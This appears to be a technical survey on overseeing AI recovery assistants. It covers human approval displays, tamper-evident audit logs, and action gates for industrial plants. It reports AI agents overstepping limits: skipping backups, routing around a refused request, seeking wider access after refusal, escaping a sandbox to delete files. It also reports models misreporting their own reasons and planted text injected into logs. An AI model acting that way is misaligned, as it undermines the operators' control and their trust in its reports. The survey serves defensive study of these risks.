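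These were scripted local tests in which no model chose the steps. The static version could not detect a change, so its score of zero was predictable. The results show that live checks can work without blocking legitimate repairs. The tests did not measure how the checks would perform across a large network where news of a withdrawal takes time to spread.

In 16 of the 112 cases the authorisation service was unavailable, and the live version refused to act. An outage may well disable that service too, so the shop's emergency access should not depend on the systems it is meant to repair.

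Ma and colleagues also tested how real models behave when a protective step, such as a backup before a file change, fails. In 41 of 249 runs with a targeted fault, the agent went ahead without the protection. Even with no fault, 84 of 251 runs lacked a required protection. Most of the seven models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in its 36 targeted runs.

The researchers then added a gate that required evidence of the protection before each operation. They observed 97 violations without the gate and none in the 576 runs with it. But with faults present, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the gate just blocked operations, and 21 of 33 when it also reported what was missing and how to provide it. A recovery gate should also report this information, for example that a database change needs a fresh backup and which backup service still works.

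### What the approver needs to see

Many operators rely on human approval, and some laws require human oversight of certain AI systems. The value of an approval depends heavily on what the approver sees.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor an innocently named file that it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays.

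| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from more information. Going from the log to a plain statement of the consequence, with links to the evidence, may have helped further. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where each display led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

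For the planted downgrade, such a display could read: "This will interrupt the database and install a version with known security flaws. The advice comes from text that a website visitor typed at 14:43." The database administrator could open the log entry and the change records from the same screen. She should also see how to undo the action and how long that would take, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

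Even with the best display, volunteers recruited through social media approved about one harmful request in four. An administrator knows her systems better than they do, so she might catch more of these requests. But harmful requests are rare in practice, and people who almost always see harmless ones may stop looking closely.

The display must also identify the right target. In *Spike-Killer*, Zeng and Yang (2026) report an incident from a human-approved workflow on a single Windows computer. An agent-assisted command was meant to remove one start-up entry but deleted the whole list, including entries for security software. A later check revealed the loss, and they rebuilt the entries. They conclude that approval is not enough if the proposed target is misleading, and that software should reject any target wider than the object requested.

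### Approval by habit

People who receive many requests often begin to approve them without thinking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Incident reports leave out cases where a reviewer prevented the damage, so they cannot show how often review works.

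In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or reject each action let through about 40% of those seven.

Yan had another group write standing rules in advance. Each rule allowed a type of action, forbade it or required the agent to ask. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that the group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually approved the action when asked. A recovery team should therefore decide as many cases as it can in advance, with rules that allow or forbid an action outright.

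*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses every action on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions, and sends only the rest to a human. The risk depends on whether somebody can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would cause. The shop could forbid the assistant to change database versions, allow it to collect more logs, and have it ask the engineer about a rollback. She can also approve a whole plan at once, such as the rollback of all twelve servers, instead of answering twelve separate prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several products that offer this kind of approval.

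A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an assistant deserves wider permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. When one practitioner in the study refused several requests, the agent continued by another route. To prevent this, the shop's gate should record the refused result, such as an older database version, and block any command that would produce it.

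### Who decides at night?

In Jing's design, the system refuses a request for approval if nobody answers within a fixed time, and the record attributes the refusal to the system, not to a person. An attacker therefore gains nothing by waiting until nobody is watching. But if the engineer who should approve a rollback is asleep, the checkout stays broken until somebody wakes up.

The shop can reduce that delay by deciding during the day what the assistant may do unattended. It might allow a rollback if the release is less than a day old, is not a security fix and did not change the format of stored orders. The assistant would have to base the decision on trusted evidence, such as memory readings, and would get one attempt. For anything else, the system would phone the on-call engineer and then, after ten minutes, a second one. If neither answered, it could close the checkout and show customers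 a message. Closing the checkout loses sales but prevents half-finished orders and further damage to data.

Emergency access is also most open to abuse at night, when a tired engineer may be working alone with a growing queue of failed payments and a confident explanation from the assistant. The shop should still require a second person, even if only by phone.

In Jing's unattended test, the assistant was refused and then tried on its own initiative to get wider access. It failed because nobody was there to grant it. An engineer on duty would have seen the request. Jing describes such requests as a remaining route for attack, but he did not measure how often people agree to them.

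## What must the audit log contain, and how can it be trusted?

The audit log must contain enough information for an engineer, insurer or regulator to find out why the shop replaced a release on the assistant's advice, and whether the visitor's message played any part. They may be asking months after the checkout is working again, and they must be able to find the answer without relying on anyone's memory or the assistant's own account.

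*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes an audit log from the debugging log that most systems already keep. An audit log has an entry for every decision, uses the same fields in every entry, and reveals later changes. It should also let someone who has only some of the entries narrow down what could have happened. Developers write a debugging log for themselves and choose which events to mention and how to word them. The operator may keep only a sample of it, or delete it after two weeks.

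Public descriptions of AI agents mostly cover logs used for debugging. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers and other documents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or step-by-step traces, but only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only two clearly explained how to undo or repair an action's effects. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls that the documents don't mention. A typical trace shows that an agent sent a message but not who authorised it, a gap that Sharma and Shah (2026) also describe in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*.

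### Entries for the checkout rollback

The following entries cover the rollback from the first alert until the service recovered. They refer to observations O1 to O8 in the provenance record.

| Entry | Time | Event | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14:40 | Request | Alert on response time; standing grant under which the assistant starts; employee responsible for the grant | Alerting system |
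| A2 | 14:47 | Evidence retrieved | Queries, results and hashes for O1 to O8, including the visitor's text | Search tools |
| A3 | 14:48 | Model call | Model version, prompt version, settings, complete input and output | Software around the model |
| A4 | 14:48 | Proposal | Return twelve checkout servers to release 8.1; hash of the script; the assistant's stated reasons | Software around the model |
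| A5 | 14:48 | Gate decision | Ask the on-call engineer, under rule 9 of policy version 31 | Policy gate |
| A6 | 14:52 | Approval | Engineer's identity, the exact screen she saw, hash of the script, approval number | Approval service |
| A7 | 14:53 | Execution | Exact command, credential used, script hash computed again | Executor |
| A8 | 14:56 | Result | Release 8.1 runs on all twelve servers | Deployment system |
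| A9 | 15:20 | Outcome | Response time within its limit since 15:05; no backlog of payments | Monitoring system |
| A10 | 15:20 | Reversal | None needed; the plan was to reinstall release 8.2 | Incident lead |

The prompt version in A3 identifies the standing instructions that surround the evidence. Changing these instructions can alter the assistant's behaviour even if the model stays the same. A5 includes the policy version because the shop may later change its rules, and an auditor has to judge the decision by the rules in force when it was made. A6 includes the screen because the volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues tested approved far more harmful requests when shown a short description than when shown a fuller display. The word "approved" alone doesn't show what the engineer had a chance to notice. Without A10, a reader could not tell whether nobody reversed the rollback or an entry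 is missing.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested how much such fields help. The researchers prepared 240 runs of an agent, half of them normal and half with a planted fault, such as an approval that the agent used twice or an injected instruction with a false claim about its source. They then used different kinds of log to try to detect each fault and the step where it began.

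| Log | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full audit entries | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace caused false alarms because it had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked like violations. The full entries led to the correct step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but in only 48.3% when the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of content to its source. The same team designed the entries and chose the faults, so the 98.3% is weak evidence of how well the entries would work in real incidents. The drop is better evidence, because it shows that finding the correct step depended heavily on the source fields.

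### Why the assistant's explanation is only a claim

Entry A4 includes the assistant's reasons for the rollback: memory began to rise when release 8.2 went live, and nobody had changed the database version. A language model generates such an explanation like any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation that led to the proposal. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes that a model may misreport what it read and why it acted, and therefore has the software around the model write every entry.

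An auditor can check the stated reasons against the other entries. If the assistant claims to have consulted the change records, A2 should contain the query. If a proposal from 14:48 cites a memory reading from 14:50, the explanation is false. If every reason passes these checks, the auditor knows that the evidence supported the rollback, which matters most to the shop, but still doesn't know whether the visitor's message also influenced the model.

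Running the model again on the same input may not reproduce the original output. The models Jing tested often gave different verdicts on identical cases, even at the most predictable setting. He also points out that providers may change hosted models without notice. The log must therefore keep the original output.

Repeated runs can still provide statistical evidence. Suppose the shop runs the saved input a hundred times with the visitor's text and a hundred times without it, and the model proposes the downgrade in 30 of the runs with the text and in none of the others. The text clearly affects the model's proposals, but these runs don't establish what effect it had at 14:48.

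The policy gate is easier to audit because it applies fixed rules. As Tallam notes, the same request, permissions, session history and rules always lead to the same decision. An auditor can therefore reproduce the decision in A5 exactly if the log contains all these inputs.

### Chaining the entries together

An intruder who tricked the engineer into approving a harmful change would have a reason to alter A6 afterwards, and so would an engineer who approved one carelessly. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

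$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is entry number $i$, $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end, $H$ is a hash function, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on all earlier entries. If somebody replaces the engineer's name in A6, the stored $h_6$ no longer matches the entry, and recomputing the chain from that point also gives different values for $h_7$ to $h_{10}$. Removing A6 or swapping it with A7 also causes a mismatch with the stored hashes.

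The chain alone does not protect the end of the log. If an intruder deletes A9 and A10, the hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$ still match their entries, and the log looks as if it ended at A8. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also change A6 and compute new values for $h_6$ to $h_{10}$, because the hash function uses no secret.

To detect both tricks, the shop has to store the newest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with another company. If the shop sends out $h_{10}$ at 15:21, nobody can later present a log that leads to a different value without being noticed. Entries written since the last copy are still unprotected, so the shop should send the newest hash after every approved action, not just once a night.

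### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed the case in which an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log. Their method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only somebody with a secret key can compute. The key changes after every entry. In simplified form:

$$m_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(r_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = F(k_i)$$

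The machine uses the key $k_i$ to compute the code $m_i$ for entry $r_i$. It then derives the next key with the function $F$ and erases the old one. $F$ is a one-way function, so anyone can compute it but nobody can feasibly reverse it. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check every entry.

Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's logging machine at 15:00, after A8. He finds $k_9$, so he can forge A9 and every later entry. He can't compute $k_6$ from it, so he can't alter the approval without detection. Schneier and Kelsey's method also prevents him from reading the earlier entries.

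If the intruder deletes A7 and A8, he needs $k_7$ to continue the log, but the machine has already erased it. A log that just stops is harder to recognise as incomplete. The machine should therefore write an entry at fixed intervals even when nothing happens, so that missing entries are noticeable.

*Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a mailing list post, reproduces a message in which Kelsey describes the method's main limit. An entry protected by the keys is reliable only if the machine was still trustworthy when it wrote the entry. If the shop's executor reports a successful rollback that never took place, the key will protect that false report as well as a true one.

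### Proving one entry among a million

An insurer may want to check only the approval in A6. With a simple chain, the insurer would have to process every later entry to check A6 against the newest hash, and a busy log may contain hundreds of thousands of them.

A Merkle tree shortens the check. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, level by level, until a single hash remains, called the tree head. Changing any entry changes the tree head. To prove that A6 is in the log, the shop supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The insurer uses them to recompute the tree head and compares the result with a tree head it received earlier.

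Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log with a million entries requires

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

neighbouring hashes. At the common size of 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes. It also protects confidentiality, because the insurer sees A6 and twenty hashes but none of the other entries.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a tree structure for logs whose keeper may be dishonest. Auditors can ask the keeper to prove that an entry is still present and that the current log agrees with the one they saw before. In tests, the log handled more than 1,750 new entries or 8,000 audits per second, far more than a recovery assistant is likely to need. Crosby and Wallach also stress the importance of auditing, since tampering can go unnoticed if nobody requests the proofs.

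### An intact log can still be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every entry it should. Hashes and keys protect integrity, but they can't reveal an event that no program recorded or an entry that disappeared before it reached the hash chain.

Jing found that log entries can disappear without any attacker. In his main benchmark, where the cases ran one after another, his full design recorded every required step. But when two programs wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the entries were lost without warning. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. The simultaneous writes also damaged twelve lines.

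The rollback has ten entries from several programs. If each entry had an independent 31.32% chance of being lost, all ten would survive only about 2% of the time. At the rate for two writers, they would all survive about 36% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real losses probably cluster around busy moments. Still, even a small loss could remove the record of the approval.

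Jing stopped the loss of log entries by letting only one program write at a time and making it save each entry to disk before the next program could begin. He then found no losses with one, two, four or eight writers, in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log had also silently skipped damaged lines, so he recommends a separate check that counts them.

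A hash chain may not reveal that log entries are missing. If some entries are lost before a program collects and chains the rest, the chain will still be valid. Each writer should therefore number its entries before sending them. A jump from 41 to 43 then shows that an entry is missing, but numbering can't detect the loss of the last entry or an entry that a program failed to create.

### Which entries should exist?

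To find those gaps, an auditor needs a list of the entries that the event should have produced. Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose setting the rules for this list before anyone examines the log. In their constructed example, a program asks an identity service to disable an account. There should be four records if the controller refuses the request, including one of the refusal, and seven if the request goes ahead. A missing execution record is therefore not a gap when the log contains a record of the refusal, but its absence alone doesn't prove that anybody refused.

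Their assessment has three possible results. It is "complete" if the auditor knows which records were due and has an acceptable one for each. It is "incomplete" if at least one due record is definitely absent. In all other cases it is "unknown", for example when the auditor can't tell whether a search covered every place where the record might be.

In the main example, the program sends its request at minute 7. At minute 12, a status report lists the outcome as unknown. This report is acceptable, but it can't replace the record of the final result, which is due by minute 30. At minute 31 the final record is still missing, so the assessment is incomplete. The record arrives at minute 40. A new assessment at minute 41 is complete but marks the record as late.

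The rules for this example require the final record to come from the identity service, because the program that sent the request can confirm only that it sent it, not that the account was disabled. In the checkout case, A8 should come from the deployment system, not the assistant. Even a complete set of entries for this rollback doesn't show that the assistant made no other attempts. To rule out others, the auditor needs a reliable list of all attempts.

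### Reconstructing events from partial records

Some entries may remain missing. Tallam requires that the rest should still limit what could have happened. Let $E'$ be the entries an auditor has, and $\mathrm{Rec}(E')$ the set of actions that are possible given those entries. The reconstruction must satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{actual actions} \subseteq \mathrm{Rec}(E')$$

$$E' \subseteq E'' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Rec}(E'') \subseteq \mathrm{Rec}(E')$$

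A reconstruction from the audit log must include every action that took place, but it may also include some that did not. Adding entries to the log should narrow the range of possible actions or leave it unchanged.

Suppose A7 and A8 are missing. A6 shows that the engineer approved one script, which returns the checkout servers to release 8.1. The executor may have run the script on all twelve servers, some of them or none. The executor had no approval to change the database, so the auditor can rule out a database downgrade if every command has to pass through the gate. A version report from each server would show how much of the rollback took place.

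This reasoning fails if the software treats a missing entry as proof that nothing happened. Each entry should therefore identify the entries before and after it in the process, so that an auditor who has A6 knows an execution entry should follow.

Tallam tested a reconstruction program on a thousand synthetic sequences of actions, and the program never left out an action that had taken place. The evidence is less clear for the definition's second condition, which requires the range of possible actions to narrow as entries are added, because the reconstruction never shrank in the reported test.

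### Keeping the log out of the assistant's reach

An assistant that can edit the audit log can erase the traces of its own mistakes, and an attacker who controls the assistant can do the same. Jing therefore keeps the log outside the area where the agent can write. His tests show that an operator has to check this boundary. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's working folder, but only on the disk volume that contained the folder. On another volume, a command deleted a decoy file without any error message, so an audit log stored there would have been exposed.

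In a comparison run without the sandbox, two commands reached Jing's live system through a network path and deleted a protected file. A separate check detected the deletion, and he restored the file. The shop would do better to keep its log on a different machine that accepts new entries but prevents the assistant from changing or deleting old ones.

Even a protected log contains only what other programs send to it. If the assistant finds a database password in an old runbook and connects directly, the gate and the executor have nothing to record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such unlogged routes as an unsolved problem. But the database and the deployment system keep their own records, and the shop can compare these with the audit log to look for actions that appear in one but not the other.

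Each change in the deployment or database records should match an execution entry and a valid approval. If it doesn't, somebody may have bypassed the gate. Each execution entry should also match a change in the system concerned. If it doesn't, the command may have failed, or the executor may have reported something that never happened. For the checkout, the auditor should find twelve rollbacks in the deployment records and no version change in the database records.

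The assistant must not be able to alter these records either. The executor should attach the approval number to each command so that the auditor can match entries by number instead of by time, since clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly.

### Privacy, passwords and storage

An auditor needs the model's complete input to judge the proposal fully. That input may include customers' names and addresses from the error log, or a password that a faulty program wrote there. If the shop copies all of it into a log that nobody may alter, it creates a permanent collection of sensitive data.

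Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private records and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. They suggest giving each group its own view of the same events, linked by a common identifier. An auditor might see the permissions and rules behind the rollback, while a customer whose order failed would see only what happened to that order.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes storing hashes and pointers in the audit log, and the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or restricted to certain people. In the checkout case, A3 would contain a hash of the model's input and a pointer to the full text. An auditor with permission could open the text and confirm that it matches the hash. If the shop later deletes the text for privacy reasons, the hash chain remains valid, but nobody can check what the model read.

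A plain hash does not always conceal the original value. Someone who suspects that the hash stands for a customer's surname can hash a list of surnames and look for a match. The paper therefore suggests keyed hashes for identifiers, because an outsider can't test guesses without the secret key.

A pointer is useful only while its target exists. The shop's metrics store might combine old readings into hourly averages after two weeks. Query 311 would then return different numbers, and their hash would not match the one in A2. The shop should therefore save each query's result as well as the query.

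Passwords need to be removed before an entry joins the chain, because any later edit would break the chain. Tallam allows the software to redact an entry before sealing it, and handles corrections by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. If a password still ends up in the log, the shop has to replace that password. It is safer for the executor to add credentials when it runs a command, so that they never appear in the model's input.

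Deleting old entries to save space also affects the chain. The shop can keep enough hashes to verify the remaining entries, or accept a date before which nobody can check the log. Legal retention periods limit how soon it may delete entries.

The log entries are small, averaging 524 bytes in the tests for *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At that size, a run with a thousand entries would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte, plus space for the full texts. Screenshots for a thousand steps take up far more, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

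A long log can also slow the gate, which has to look up approvals in it. With a 50,000-line log, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a new approval. He estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log this long within a month or two. Searching from the end of the log reduced the time to less than a millisecond, but finding the oldest entry took 228 milliseconds.

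An attacker may try to flood the log with entries. In the checkout case, a visitor could trigger alerts by sending thousands of failing requests, and each alert could start the assistant and produce more entries. The shop can limit how often alerts start the assistant, and reserve storage for records of approvals and executions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes flooding as another unsolved problem.

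### When the next model reads the log

Entry A2 preserves the visitor's advice to downgrade the database because an auditor must be able to see it. If the shop later asks a model to write the incident report or search for similar cases, that model will read the advice too. A valid hash shows only that the visitor's text is unchanged, but a developer may treat everything in the log as trusted. The planted text could then influence a later repair, even after the shop has closed the original field.

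A model that checks the log for violations can be manipulated in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends saving the checking model's input and output, which lets somebody discover the manipulation later but doesn't prevent it. The paper therefore favours ordinary software wherever possible, to compare hashes, count how often the assistant used an approval and match identifiers. Wording in the log cannot cause this software to ignore a mismatch. In the test with planted faults, these checks detected 91.7% of the faults without a model and raised no false alarms.

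For work that needs a model, the visitor's text should keep its untrusted label in the audit log. The software can show the model a placeholder and leave the original in the separate store, where an investigator can open it. The incident report can then record that a visitor planted advice about the database without repeating that advice to every assistant that reads the report.

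## What changes when the action moves physical equipment?

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its physical effects. The shop can undo a mistaken checkout rollback by reinstalling release 8.2, but if a plant operator opens the wrong valve and two chemicals mix, closing the valve will not separate them.

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, for example in power grids, pipelines and factories. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts an industrial company's equipment into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom, through local controllers and control-room systems, to the business network at the top. Language models typically run in the business network, sometimes on data exported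 from the plant. An assistant that changes a valve setting brings a language model much closer to the machinery.

A command that is routine in an office can be dangerous in a plant. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a paper on automated responses to cyberattacks, gives the examples of blocking a network address and ending a program. In a plant, these steps can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller.

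Waiting can be dangerous too, because heat and pressure may keep rising while an engineer considers a request for approval. Plants therefore have several layers of protection that work without an assistant. Controllers adjust valves and pumps to hold each measurement at a target, called a setpoint. Alarms warn the operators when a measurement leaves its normal range. If the measurement reaches a dangerous limit, a separate safety instrumented system applies an automatic rule, called an interlock, that forces the equipment into a safer state, for example by shutting off the heating.

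A recovery assistant belongs above these layers. It may propose a new setpoint or start a standby pump, but it must have no means of changing a safety limit or switching off an interlock, so that the safety system still works if someone deceives the assistant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and recommends that the model never have authority to execute actions. Aghaee and Shaker's review, *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* (2026), found that advice and diagnosis are among the most credible uses of language models and that direct participation in control is the least mature.

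### From a detected fault to a tested action

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a recovery system for two simulated plants: a mixing unit with four tanks, and a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. In one of the reactor's faults, deposits build up and weaken the cooling. The controller opens the cooling valve as far as it can, but the temperature keeps rising. The system responds as follows:

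1. Ordinary monitoring software compares the measurements with their normal ranges and reports the fault.
2. A program queries a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's parts and the relations between them. It retrieves the relevant equipment, operating limits and permitted changes of operating state.
3. A language model uses this extract to plan a path from the faulty state to an acceptable one.
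4. A second model call turns the plan into commands, such as a lower setpoint for the inflow.
5. A digital twin, which is a computer model of the plant, simulates the commands with the fault still present.
6. Fixed rules check the simulated result against the interlocks, the operating limits and the time allowed for recovery.
7. If the commands fail, the software tells the model which check they failed and asks for a new proposal. After too many failures, a fixed safety routine takes over.
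8. If they pass, the system applies them and keeps a trace of the decision for later review.

The accepted repair for the weakened cooling was to reduce the inflow. With less material, the reaction produces less heat, so the plant can keep running at lower output.

The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small models. The table gives the number of successful recoveries out of ten.

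| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Deposits on the cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

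GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the mixing unit needed. Its mistakes with the weakened pump were excess actions, in which the second model call switched on the main pump even though the plan avoided it. With the faulty sensor, the plan itself was wrong because it used a bypass when the normal route still worked.

Retries corrected many small mistakes but not a persistent misunderstanding. In the six failed runs with the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini used up its retries without finding an acceptable setting. The researchers count a reactor run as failed when the fixed routine has to take over, so the plant may still have been safe in those runs.

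The monitoring software identified the fault for the models, which made their task easier. Vyas and colleagues also point out that the digital twin can only test a repair against faults that someone has already modelled. Runs took an average of about 30 to 55 seconds, which suits slow processes but not equipment that needs a response within milliseconds.

Some plants have no physical model detailed enough for such tests. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a forecasting model to predict what a proposed action would do. The paper reports better results on data from a water treatment plant than with two other types of neural network. A forecast learned from past data may still be unreliable for an action that nobody has tried in that plant.

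### May the action go ahead?

An assistant may lack the authority to make a repair that works in simulation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for judging both whether an industrial recommendation works and whether the assistant has the authority to act on it. The assistant fills in an action record with the proposed action, its diagnosis, the evidence it cites, the checks performed, its authority, its confidence and a way to recover if the action fails. Software then compares the record with a profile of the plant's structure, hazards and procedures.

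The comparison has seven tiers. The examples of refusals below are invented.

| Tier | Question | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | It names a pump that the plant does not have |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, current and consistent? | The pressure reading is an hour old |
| T2 | Does the record address the relevant hazard? | It treats an overheating reactor as a quality problem |
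| T3 | Do the assistant's authority and the procedures permit the action? | Nobody has verified the sensor, as the procedure requires |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? | The simulated pressure crosses a safety limit |
| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other permitted ones? | None, since this tier only ranks |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the judgement? | None, since this tier only supports audits |

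An action that fails any tier from T0 to T4 receives no score at all. Otherwise its score is

$$A = 0.15\,s_1 + 0.15\,s_2 + 0.20\,s_3 + 0.30\,s_4 + 0.20\,s_5$$

where $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the results for T1 to T5, each between 0 and 1. A highly useful action therefore cannot make up for missing authority. The weights are a choice made for this release, and Misra and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate tiers first.

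The assistant can lose authority during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but it cannot gain authority by requesting it. Recommendations to verify a reading, hold the current state or call a human count as proper actions, because otherwise a test would reward the assistant for intervening on poor evidence.

The August 2026 release covers two plants, a cooled reactor and a distillation column. In one of the column's cases, the assistant must call a human because it lacks the authority to act. The same project wrote both plant profiles, and it lists a comparison of language models as a next step. A profile with a wrong limit or an outdated procedure would produce wrong verdicts even if the software applied it consistently.

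### Five checks compared in one simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested these gates against other checks. They also helped create ADMITBench, so this is not an independent test. Their simulated plant has a reactor and a distillation column, with eight controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. The assistant can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but it can't alter or bypass the interlocks.

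The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an assistant, 18 ended in a plant stop. They then compared five arrangements. The first applied any command with a valid format and range. The other four added, respectively, a second call to the same model as a judge, a 30-minute simulation, ADMIT gates T0 to T3, and ADMIT gates T0 to T4. Gate T4 includes a simulation. The table gives the number of plant stops.

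| Added check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gates T0 to T3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Gates T0 to T4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the first column of results, the assistant could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the others, it acted once per fault and again only after a serious new alarm or pump failure. The diagnosis and feedback also differed, so the two GPT-5 nano columns are not directly comparable.

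Every arrangement had fewer stops than the plant without an assistant. The added checks helped most when GPT-5 nano kept intervening and when the model was weak. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Llama 3.2 3B may have improved so much because having to fill in a structured record led it to the right command, rather than because of refusals. Without a check, it did nothing in four scenarios where a single pump had failed, but with gates T0 to T3 it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes.

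Refusals can also do harm. With repeated decisions, the judge model refused some proposals that could have helped and allowed others that preceded a plant stop. Vyas and Mercangöz did not measure how often each happened. Many of the gates' refusals were for faults in the record, such as a missing procedure step or a citation to evidence that was not in the trusted log. In an emergency, an assistant could lose time correcting the record of a good repair.

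The simulation check initially required a complete recovery, so it accepted the first proposal in only 3% of GPT-5 nano's repeated decisions. If no proposal met that standard, the check could select the best partial remedy, as long as it was better than doing nothing. A plant that left out this fallback might block nearly every useful action.

In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns vapour from the column back into liquid, lost most of its cooling. No single action the researchers tested could keep the plant within its limits. In such cases the assistant should call a human or allow a controlled shutdown, so the number of plant stops alone is not a fair measure of a safeguard.

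The researchers paused the simulated plant whenever the assistant was deciding, so the tests don't show the effect of slow decisions. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, an unattended plant stops 6.9 minutes later. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 6.75 minutes per decision, which would leave almost no time to detect the fault or for the repair to take effect. GPT-5 nano with gates T0 to T3 took 28 seconds.

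### What a physical check catches and misses

One of the faults makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. An integrity label would not reveal this, because the sensor is a trusted source. The monitoring software can detect it because the false reading no longer fits the other measurements. It has learned from normal operation how 42 values vary together, and computes

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{42} (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2$$

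Here $z_i$ is a current value on a standard scale, and $\hat{z}_i$ is the value the normal pattern predicts. In a separate test, the software confirmed within a minute that the pressure reading was false. It compares only the numbers, so it would react the same way to a broken sensor, a calibration error or an intruder's false value. A slow drift might take longer to detect, and an intruder who altered several readings consistently might escape detection.

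Simulation can likewise show that a proposed valve setting would overheat the reactor, whether the setting came from planted text, an old manual or the model's own mistake.

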